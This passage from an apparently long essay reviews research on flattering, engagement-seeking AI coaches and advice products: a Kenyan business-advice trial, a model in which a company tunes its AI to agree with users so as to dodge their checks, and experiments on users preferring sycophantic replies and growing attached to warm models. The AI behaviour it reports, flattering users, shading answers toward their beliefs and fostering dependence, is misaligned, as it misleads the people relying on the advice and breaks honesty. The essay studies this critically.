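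The people who lost money may not have realised that the advice was to blame. Nobody seems to have asked them directly, but there is some indirect evidence. The weaker group used the AI at least as much as the stronger one, with a median of nine messages against eight. The researchers also asked all participants to rate the quality and relevance of the business advice they had received, and access to the AI made no consistent difference to the answers in either group. This is weak evidence, since the question about quality covered advice from every source, including friends and suppliers. Still, if the weaker group had felt badly let down by the AI, one might expect their answers to show it.

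An owner could easily miss the damage. Across the whole sample, average monthly profits rose from about 19,600 Kenyan shillings before the experiment to about 25,800 afterwards. A shopkeeper who followed the AI's advice to offer discounts might have seen her profits grow by a fifth and recommended the AI to her neighbours, with no way of knowing that her profits would have grown by a third without the discounts. Harm from a personal coach may be even harder to notice, because most of what people want from one is far harder to measure than profit.

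The researchers told users that the AI might give incorrect or unhelpful advice and encouraged them to think carefully about what to act on. These general warnings evidently did not enable the weaker group to tell good suggestions from bad. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some existing knowledge to get the most from an AI's advice. If so, the people who most need advice may also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

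This pattern is far from universal. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reviews several studies in which AI gave the largest gains to less skilled or less experienced workers. But most earlier experiments gave people a well-defined task, such as writing a press release, where an AI's output is usually either good enough to use or not. People running a business or making decisions about their lives have to choose among many plausible suggestions. AI models have also improved a lot since GPT-4, and a current one might give the weaker businesses fewer bad ideas to choose from.

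Expertise in the subject doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without an AI. Their skill at questioning the AI, filtering its answers and checking them predicted who gained from it, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Those with little of this skill gained little or even did worse. Giving participants diagrams of how the subject's concepts fitted together made the results more even. Perhaps a coaching AI could likewise do more to help users judge its advice, if its maker had a reason to build it that way.

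### How selective checking can encourage flattery

Users who can't judge advice by its results can still check some of it against another source, but these checks may not keep a company honest. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, where a company wants its AI to look as reliable as advertised, the way people choose which answers to check can make flattery profitable.

The model covers questions with numerical answers. An honest AI starts from what the user already believes and moves towards its own evidence. Its precision, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that distance it moves. The bookkeeper, for example, expects to find a new job in three months. If the AI's evidence points to eleven months and its precision on careers is 0.5, it moves halfway, and its best estimate is seven months. With the same evidence, an AI with a precision of 0.8 would answer 9.4 months.

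More reliable AIs therefore tend to give bolder answers. Suppose the company advertises a precision of 0.8, but its AI's precision on careers is only 0.5. The company can then make the AI look better by exaggerating. If the user never checks any answers, the company's best policy is to multiply each departure from her expectations by √(0.8 / 0.5), or about 1.26, so the AI says about eight months instead of seven. Even if she checks every answer, the multiplier only falls to about 1.09, still above the honest value of 1.

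Cheng and Reshidi measure the damage that a check does, even when the AI has been truthful, by how far it lowers the user's log odds, on average, that the AI is as good as advertised. (The odds are the probability that it is, divided by the probability that it isn't, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that.) If β_L is the AI's real precision on the topic and β_H is the advertised precision, the cost of one check is

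D₀ = ½ × [R − 1 − ln R], where R = (1 − β_L) / (1 − β_H)

With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, R = 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and ln R is about 0.916. So D₀ = ½ × (2.5 − 1 − 0.916), or about 0.29. A fall of 0.29 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about 0.75. If the bookkeeper had put the chance that the AI was as good as advertised at 50%, a typical check would lower her estimate to about 43%.

The company's total loss of reputation has three parts:

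Loss = D(Q, P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r − T)²] / (2v)

where:

- D(Q, P) measures how different the AI's usual spread of answers, Q, is from the spread P that an AI as good as advertised would produce. It is zero when they match.
- α is the chance that the user checks a particular answer.
- T is the AI's honest estimate and r is the answer it gives, both measured from what the user expected.
- v is the variance that would remain in an estimate from an AI as good as advertised.
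- E means the average over all the answers the AI might give.

The first part is the damage done by the answers themselves, which pushes the company towards boldness. The second is the damage that checks would do to the company even if the AI were honest. The third is the extra damage when a check exposes an answer that the company has shifted.

If the user checks every answer equally often, the second part is the same whatever the AI tells her. The company exaggerates, and only the third part limits how far. But if she rarely checks answers near what she expected and often checks surprising ones, the company can avoid checks by moving answers towards her expectations. It loses little from a small shift, because the third part depends on the square of the distance. Halving the shift quarters that loss but only halves the gain from fewer checks. So if her checking rises steeply enough with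 surprise, the gain outweighs both the loss from distortion and the advantage of looking bold. For some questions, the company then does best if the AI tells her something closer to what she already believes than its own evidence warrants.

If she checked contradictions no more often than other answers, the company would be as willing to contradict her as to agree with her. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, Cheng and Reshidi's conditions guarantee some flattery if she checks fewer than about 19% of unsurprising answers and nearly all very surprising ones, provided that her rate of checking rises steeply enough in between.

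The problem gets worse the more the company exaggerates its AI's precision. In the paper's example where the company shifts about 85% of the AI's assessments towards the user's beliefs, the advertised precision is 0.97 and the real one is 0.3. By the same formula, the loss from one check is then about 9.6, over thirty times as large as before. A company that advertises spectacular results in mathematics therefore has more to lose when a user checks its AI's mediocre career advice. But if the AI knows almost nothing about a topic, its honest answers would all be suspiciously close to what the user thinks, and the company goes back to exaggerating.

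Cheng and Reshidi link an AI's reputation to whether users keep using it. Each answer gives a user a little more evidence about the AI, and she leaves once she is convinced enough that it is worse than advertised. The company can't adjust each answer by hand, but it can decide during training how the model's answers will depend on the information it has.

The model depends on strong assumptions. The user and the AI start with the same correctly calibrated uncertainty about the question, and all errors follow a normal distribution. The company knows how precise its AI is on the topic. The user understands the company's reporting policy and is certain that an AI as good as advertised would be honest. Her habit of checking is fixed in advance, and a check reveals the exact truth.

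The last of these fits personal advice poorly. The bookkeeper can ask a friend in recruitment how long a job search usually takes, but nobody can tell her for certain whether she should leave her husband. Cheng and Reshidi argue that imperfect checks would weaken the incentive to avoid scrutiny but not remove it. If checking were impossible, however, their model would predict exaggeration rather than flattery. The model fits best where users can check some things, such as the evidence for a diet, and may explain less about advice on a marriage.

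A sensible person would also not necessarily check surprising answers more. In the model, a surprising answer is more likely to have come from a reliable AI, which is a reason to check it less. Checking it more makes sense if a mistake would do more harm when the answer differs from what she expected. That could easily be true of the bookkeeper, who might resign because of one answer and do nothing after another.

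In the British trial, participants who found the AI's advice surprising were more likely to follow it, which seems to count against the idea that surprise makes people suspicious. But Luettgau and colleagues recorded whether people followed the advice, not whether they checked it first. Some participants may have followed surprising advice because they checked it and found it was sound.

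## Whether users prefer advice that flatters them

Users who can't tell that advice is harming them may still dislike it. If bad advice were also tedious to read, people would stop using a bad AI coach even if they never connected it to the harm, and the company that built it would have a reason to improve it.

Several studies published in 2026 examined whether people like flattery from an AI, and their results seem to conflict. In some, people clearly preferred the flattering AI, while in another they rated a more flattering version slightly worse.

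### Advice about quarrels

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first measured how often 11 AI models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did.

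Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. In one case described by The Decoder, a technology news site, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

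The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering AI felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale (25%). They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, where people felt 43–62% more in the right and were 21–28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those the AI had flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared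 with 75% of those whose AI had disapproved.

People nevertheless preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They often called it "objective" or "fair", so someone who wants honest advice might choose a flattering AI by mistake.

A friendly tone didn't explain these results. One of the experiments varied tone separately, and making a reply warm or machine-like had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make peace. In another experiment, readers who were told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought an AI had written it, but flattery swayed both groups about equally.

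### The exchange in Science

In July, Science published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepted that the experiments had established a causal effect but questioned the human comparison behind the 49% figure. The main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that popular online comments may be a poor guide to how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter each other.

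In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single comparison is perfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared the AI's judgments with those of strangers who had no stake in the quarrel, because many users expect an AI to be neutral. Using judgments from paid online workers gave similar results. Cheng and colleagues left open whether the gap between AI and human judgments would be larger or smaller if they compared the AI with friends instead.

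This dispute is about how unusual AI flattery is, so it has little effect on the experiments' findings, which came from comparing one AI reply with another. Meng's other point, which matters more to a company, is that reducing flattery could also reduce the empathy users perceive and the ease of use that leads people to adopt the product.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. Their participants received either approving or disapproving replies, never neutral ones, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people would rather hear that they were right than that they were wrong, but not whether they prefer flattery to balanced advice.

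### Flattery against neutral advice

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o that had the same instructions about tone. One agreed with users, one presented several points of view without taking sides, and one questioned what users said. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation, talked briefly with each version without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

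The flattering version got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third it would have got by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the questioning version more often mentioned objectivity. Still, 45.4% chose one of the less flattering versions, so a company like Mark Manson's, which sells a coach that challenges its users, could find plenty of customers.

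In a longer experiment, researchers followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks and randomly assigned each to one of the three versions or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

Compared with people who used the neutral AI, those who used the flattering one found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt increasingly well understood over the weeks, although the AI remembered nothing between conversations. By the end, they were nearly as willing to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. The gap between their willingness to turn to the AI and to friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point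 scale, than in the neutral group.

The flattered group was also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 points against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with others. The neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, while in the flattered group the difference was 0.13. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate that this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction.

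These effects are small, and the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory. The flattering AI was also no better or worse than the others for people's emotional well-being. But participants liked the flattering AI throughout the three weeks, so they showed no displeasure that would warn a company of a problem.

### What users' ratings reveal

People in experiments know that researchers are watching, and most are there for the money. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Anthropic's Claude instead. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users in one of three ways:

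- The user might come to believe something false, for example because Claude confirmed a story about persecution.
- The user might adopt a value judgment that isn't really their own, for example because Claude declared their partner "toxic".
- The user might hand over a personal decision or action, for example by sending a romantic message that Claude had written word for word.

Flattery was the most common route to false beliefs, but the other two categories also include advice that is bossy rather than flattering. An automatic classifier found severe cases to be rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations. The most common kind, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand, though rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

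The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that the problem had actually occurred. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings, but ratings were well below average when users had adopted a judgment or taken an action at odds with their own values. The classifier often recognised those judgments and actions by the user's regret, as when people who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "I should have listened to my own intuition", so low ratings are to be expected. People who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it's false, so they have no reason to regret it.

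The ratings can't show what users would have preferred. Suppose the bookkeeper asks Claude whether her manager is a bully, Claude says yes, and she gives a thumbs-up. She may have liked the verdict, but because the rating covers the whole conversation, she may also have liked having someone to talk to at midnight or a useful tip about her CV earlier on. She might have been just as pleased with a reply that asked for the manager's side. To find out, researchers would have to give similar users different replies to the same message and compare the ratings, and Sharma and colleagues had no such data.

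They found the same pattern within each subject area, so it isn't simply due to people rating conversations about relationships more generously. They also argue that if users found disempowering conversations obviously unpleasant, they should rate them lower, which seems right. The data are good evidence that users don't reliably dislike this kind of advice, but much weaker evidence that they prefer it.

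The researchers also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that developers use in preference training. They wrote 360 conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best ones. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies chosen at random. Anthropic had trained the preference model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it didn't favour disempowering replies the way users appeared to, though it didn't discourage them either.

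### Flattering advice that still helped

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), suggests the opposite. In the study, 1,500 American adults each made ten out of 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to invest in shares, how much money to give a stranger and how large a tax bill would be. They first said which way they were leaning. Then, depending on the task, they decided straight away, talked for a few minutes with an ordinary AI, or talked with one that the researchers had told to support their leaning.

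Even the ordinary AI was flattering. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that people leaning in opposite directions would end up further apart, as they would if the AI made a cautious investor more cautious and a bold one bolder.

Instead, they ended up closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann measured this with a simple subtraction:

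Change in the gap = (effect on people leaning up) − (effect on people leaning down)

The ordinary AI lowered the choices of people leaning up (towards a higher number, such as a larger investment) by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103. A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary. Together, these shifts narrowed the gap between the two groups by about 0.22. The gap was about 1.03 without the AI, so a few minutes of flattering advice closed roughly a fifth of it. In tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors.

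The more flattering AI did less good. About 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user, and it left almost the same gap as having no AI. Extra flattery can still be harmful compared with competent advice, even if it only cancels the benefit of a conversation.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that a flattering AI still passes on information, and that users allow for its bias. Suppose the bookkeeper hopes to earn $60,000 in her next job, and she knows that her coach shifts its salary estimates $2,000 towards whatever she hopes for. If it gives her a figure of $54,000, she can work out that its real estimate is $52,000. The flattery misleads her only if the shift is larger than she expects. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less often. This is only a correlation, and regular users may differ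 in other ways.

The result is only partly reassuring. Two people who disagree about how much to give a stranger may both be choosing well, so bringing their choices closer together isn't necessarily an improvement. The conversations lasted at most four minutes, and most of the decisions involved a few dollars or an imaginary situation. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more damage when people's sense of identity is at stake.

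### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are set side by side.

| Study | The flattering AI's rival | What people discussed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that disapproved | Quarrels | Flattered people felt more in the right and preferred the flattering AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral AI and a questioning one | Personal problems | Most people chose the flattering AI, and it slightly lowered their satisfaction with other people |
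| Sharma and colleagues | The average rated conversation | Anything users brought to Claude | Potentially disempowering conversations got more thumbs-up ratings |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI, and a more flattering AI | 30 mostly economic decisions | Ordinary flattering advice drew opposed people together, and people liked extra flattery slightly less |

Both findings can be true, because the studies compared flattering AI with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether people who consult a flattering AI end up worse off than people who consult nobody. Flattering advice may be better than no advice and still worse than honest advice.

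How much of the difference comes from flattery also depends on what the flattering AI is compared with. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared one flattering conversation about a conflict with a neutral one. The flattered group didn't blame the other person more or consider their perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but this result suggests that part of the effect in their Science paper came from criticism making people humbler rather than flattery making them more stubborn.

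The type of decision probably matters too. An AI helping with a tax estimate can be agreeable and still supply facts the user lacks. When the bookkeeper complains about her manager, the AI has only her account, so it can offer little besides questions and an opinion on who is right. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions were about matters such as sharing money with strangers, not who was at fault in a participant's own marriage.

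People can be misled even when a question has a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked people to discover a hidden rule with an AI's help. A standard GPT model hindered discovery about as much as one that deliberately looked for confirmation, and people grew more confident over three rounds. In their mathematical account, an AI can mislead a user without saying anything false, by choosing examples that fit her guess so that she never sees one that would refute it. With a tax estimate, by contrast, the AI may simply mention the right number.

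Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues mostly recorded feelings and intentions, while Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, many of them with real money at stake. "Sycophancy" can also mean different things, from approving of someone's conduct to listing more arguments for their side. Cheng and Reshidi mention a survey in which experts agreed that AI sycophancy was a significant problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviours counted.

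### How much flattery people like

The experiments hardly conflict on what users like. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval to disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that most preferred it to neutrality. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an AI that was already about as flattering as the products people use, and found no preference for more flattery. All three results are consistent with people liking an AI more as it becomes more flattering, up to a point where their liking levels off or falls.

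Conlon and Schwardmann found only a very small fall in ratings. On five-point scales, people rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. The quality of the model mattered more, with people rating GPT-5.2 about 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, whichever instructions the models had.

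Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a wider range of flattery using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, an ordinary one with no special instructions, a mildly flattering one and a strongly flattering one. Two hundred people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one version. Average satisfaction was 4.41 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.76 for the objective one. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher or lower than the ordinary one.

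Other tests showed that users of the ordinary version were giving up accuracy. The researchers asked each version factual questions and then had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the strongly flattering version 9%.

The people who rated the four versions had not seen these tests, so they didn't knowingly choose the less accurate AI. They may also have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with tone gives some reason to doubt this, because a warmer style had little effect on most of the ratings. Conversations with the objective version were also about as long as the others, which gives no sign of dissatisfaction, but people paid by researchers to chat may continue when a customer would leave.

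Preferences also vary between people and tasks. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people posted online about ChatGPT's flattery. Some had stopped trusting ChatGPT because it accepted any correction, right or wrong. Others valued its support, including a mental health professional who defended its affirming approach.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues gave novices a technical problem to solve with either a more flattering or a less flattering chatbot. People felt more engaged with the less flattering one and felt they had improved more with it. Flattery may be less attractive when it gets in the way of a result the user can see. But participants tended not to notice the flattery. One thought he had done badly with the flattering chatbot because he had asked it uninformed questions.

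People can recognise flattery when asked about it in a questionnaire. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots, on average, more than two standard deviations higher in sycophancy than restrained ones. A company could therefore learn how flattering its coach seems by asking users that directly, rather than asking whether they liked the reply.

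### What this implies for a company

If users like moderate flattery best, a company has a commercial reason not to go far beyond that level. The market's history is consistent with this. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Each model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the models had not become more flattering since 2024. OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of an overly flattering ChatGPT update also suggests that a model can flatter users too much.

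The lack of a trend could mean that companies have settled on the level of flattery users like best, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. But it could also mean that their safety teams have been counteracting commercial pressure to increase it.

The amount of flattery users like best may not be what is best for them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people moved further from their initial leanings when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments, so an AI less flattering than the ordinary one might have helped them more. But Naveed and Fain's ratings suggest that users would have liked it less if it went as far as the objective version in their study.

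A small reduction in flattery might cost a company very little. Near the top of a smooth curve, the ground is almost flat, and the drop grows roughly with the square of the distance from the peak. Take the earlier example of a company with 100,000 users that would lose $100,000 a year in revenue by removing all of its harmful flattery, and that loses $100,000 a year from the harm that people trace to it. Suppose that traced harm falls in proportion to the share of flattery removed, x. Before engineering costs, the company's gain is

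$100,000 × x − $100,000 × x²

If the company removes all the flattery (x = 1), it gains nothing. If it removes half, it avoids $50,000 in losses and gives up $25,000 in revenue. The resulting $25,000 gain is the most it can get, so it would stop there. Its users, who were losing $1 million a year, would still lose $500,000. If the engineering work cost more than $25,000, the company would do better to leave the coach as it was.

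These figures are invented, and none of the studies measured how flattery affects a company's revenue. Participants rated conversations or said which AI they would like to use again, but they did not have to decide whether to renew a subscription. The real curve could be flatter than in the example, in which case honesty would cost the company little revenue, or it could drop sharply as soon as a coach starts telling people they are wrong. Tastes also differ, so a company might earn more by giving each user as much flattery as he or she likes, which would mean agreeing most with the people who most enjoy agreement.

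## Continued use and user welfare

A high retention rate can suggest that a product helps its users, but people also keep using and paying for things out of forgetfulness, habit or attachment. A company could grant that users struggle to judge advice and enjoy flattery, and still argue that while flattery might win one good rating, few people pay for a year for something that does nothing for them. That argument is reasonable, and probably right for many products.

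### Paying without benefiting

Gyms sell self-improvement by subscription. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Over a whole membership, the average member on this contract could have saved $600.

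These members could cancel in any month, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a year. DellaVigna and Malmendier's leading explanation is that people are overconfident about how often they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel if they don't.

A monthly subscription that renews automatically may not keep a seller honest the way frequent purchases do in Klein and Leffler's theory, because the customer may not be deciding each month whether to buy again. Coaching apps sell this kind of subscription to people who mean to change a habit. Some of the subscribers they retain will be people who have forgotten about the app or still intend to start using it.

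The gym members got poor value because they went too rarely. A user of a coaching AI can get poor value even while using it every day, which is harder to spot from the company's records.

### The client who succeeds

A coach who helps a client reach her goal may lose her as a customer. For example, a bookkeeper who finds a job within a month may cancel her subscription. Dating services have a similar problem, since couples who fall in love no longer need them. Wu, Zhang and Padmanabhan (2018), in *Matchmaker competition and technology provision*, note that matchmakers may gain from matching people less well than they could, because clients then stay longer and pay more fees. They analyse when a matchmaker would choose to offer the more effective service. Cui and Hamilton (2022), in *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms*, suggest that dating platforms and their users might both gain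 from replacing subscriptions with another form of contract, where that is practical. Charging for coaching by result would in principle remove the conflict, since the seller would earn its fee when the client succeeded.

If an improvement that helps people reach their goals faster appears to hurt a coaching company's financial results, the company may assign its engineers to other work. The incentive to keep people using the product can therefore matter even if nobody deliberately makes the advice worse.

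The obvious reply is that success brings new business. A client who has found a job may recommend the coach to her friends, and may come back herself when she wants to learn to manage a team. Some invented figures show how much of this a company would need. Suppose a job-search coach costs $20 a month. A good version gets people hired in two months and earns $40 from each. A slower version takes ten months and earns $200. If each success leads on average to k further two-month subscriptions, counting both recommendations and new goals, the good version's total income from each original client is

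$40 × (1 + k + k² + …) = $40 / (1 − k)

This reaches $200 when k is 0.8. Four out of five successes would have to bring in another subscription, even if the slower version never brought in any. That is a demanding rate, although the comparison slightly favors the slower version because it leaves out the cost of serving people for ten months and the users who would give up on the slow coach in the third month.

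Whether clients recommend a coach also depends on whether they think it helped them. If people have trouble tracing harm to advice, the same will be true of benefits. A woman who gets a job after planning with the coach for three evenings may reasonably credit her own performance in the interview.

The reply works better for some products than for others. Staying fit and living with a long illness have no end point, so a person could use a coach for years and benefit throughout. A general assistant is even less likely to lose a user by solving her problem. The bookkeeper still has emails to write after she stops asking it about jobs, and she may trust it with other problems if it solved that one quickly. The conflict is strongest for a coach that does one job, charges by the month and helps people with a goal they can finish.

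### Using a product more than one wants to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people whose impulses conflict with their considered wishes. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

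The model was developed for feeds of posts and videos, but it also fits a conversation with a coaching AI if each exchange counts as one item. The bookkeeper uses the AI to plan a letter to her employer. For a while, each exchange is worth more to her than anything else she would do with the time. At some point she has what she came for and would rather go to bed. But some replies end with a remark or question so inviting that she answers without thinking, and she can leave only when a reply doesn't have that effect.

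The model needs four numbers:

- v is the value to her of each exchange while she still has a use for it.
- W is the value of spending that time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each exchange, that she still has a use for another.
- p is the chance that a reply draws her into another exchange on impulse.

The average length of a session, T, and the average net benefit to her, S, are then

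T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the useful part of the session and the second covers the part after she has got what she wanted. That second part makes the session longer but costs her time she would rather have spent elsewhere. If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, making the coach harder to leave has these effects:

| Chance that a reply draws her on (p) | Average exchanges per session | Net benefit to her |
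|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| About 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, engagement rises by 60% and the user's benefit falls by 60%. In this version of the model, the design that produces the most engagement always leaves her with no benefit. A more compelling design would make her quit, so the company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

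Longer sessions can also result from better advice. Suppose the company leaves p at zero and improves the advice, so that q rises from 0.8 to 0.875. Sessions again grow from five exchanges to eight, but this time the user's benefit rises from 5 to 8. The company can't tell from session length alone which of the two changes it has made.

The features that make a coach hard to put down, such as warmth or humour, may also make its help more valuable. If they raise the value of each useful exchange by 0.8 × p, the user's benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5. It then falls back to 5 when p is 0.75 and reaches zero when p is about 0.9, even though engagement keeps rising.

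Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy. The platform fails because it treats use as a sign of happiness, and a company with the best intentions could make the same mistake. They also make the more optimistic assumption that users know what an average visit is worth to them and stop once visiting becomes a waste of time. But someone who can't judge the advice may overrate those visits and keep coming.

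Users might try to train the product instead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to systems that adapt to each user, including chatbots. One example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Suppose a validating conversation lasts 20 minutes on average and a more challenging one lasts 8. Under the paper's basic condition, a system that maximizes engagement will offer the challenging conversation only if the user accepts validation less than 8/20, or 40%, of the time.

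A user who refuses a conversation gives up whatever comfort or help it would have given her, so refusing benefits only people who look far enough ahead. The rest end up with what suits the system. Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to show disapproval, makes it much easier for users to steer the system toward what suits them.

### A month with a friendlier AI

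Attachment, like impulse, can lead users to return to a coach that isn't helping. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of repeatedly using a relationship-seeking AI, one that shows personality, simulated feeling and interest in a continuing bond with the user.

Researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, using a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards a chosen trait as it writes. They varied the strength of the vector. At +1 the model was at its warmest and most personal, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed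 emotional and personal matters, while others discussed government policy.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. They never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful. Developers usually collect ratings of single conversations for preference training, so they probably overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm AI after a month.

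While the appeal of the warm versions faded, people grew more attached to them. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Across the month, this sadness was about 6 points higher with the warm versions, and it grew faster. People who had used them also became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. But all groups felt less understood by the AI over time, and the decline was steeper with the warm versions.

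For 23% of participants, the sadness grew over the month while their liking for the AI fell. Kirk and colleagues regard this combination as a sign that dependence may be forming. They estimate that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them instead of the cold ones. They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

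The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly just after a conversation, but after four weeks they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact or general well-being. People who had talked about their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because the political conversations helped. Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, the political group's emotional health improved and the emotional group's stayed much the same, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

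A moderate dose (+0.5) had the strongest effects on appeal and attachment, while the warmest version put people off. The researchers also tested 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at +0.28, which is closer to the most appealing dose than to the coldest or warmest. Newer models may be warmer or colder.

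The trial can't show how many people would have come back by choice, because all participants had agreed to talk to the AI every weekday. It does suggest that companies could draw opposite conclusions about warmth depending on whether they measure satisfaction or retention. A company tracking satisfaction would see the advantage of warmth shrink over the month, while one tracking retention might find users increasingly reluctant to leave.

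### Hooks at the moment of leaving

At the end of the trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. People say goodbye to commercial products too, which signals that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps responded to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging a few messages with a chatbot and then saying goodbye, 200 times for each app.

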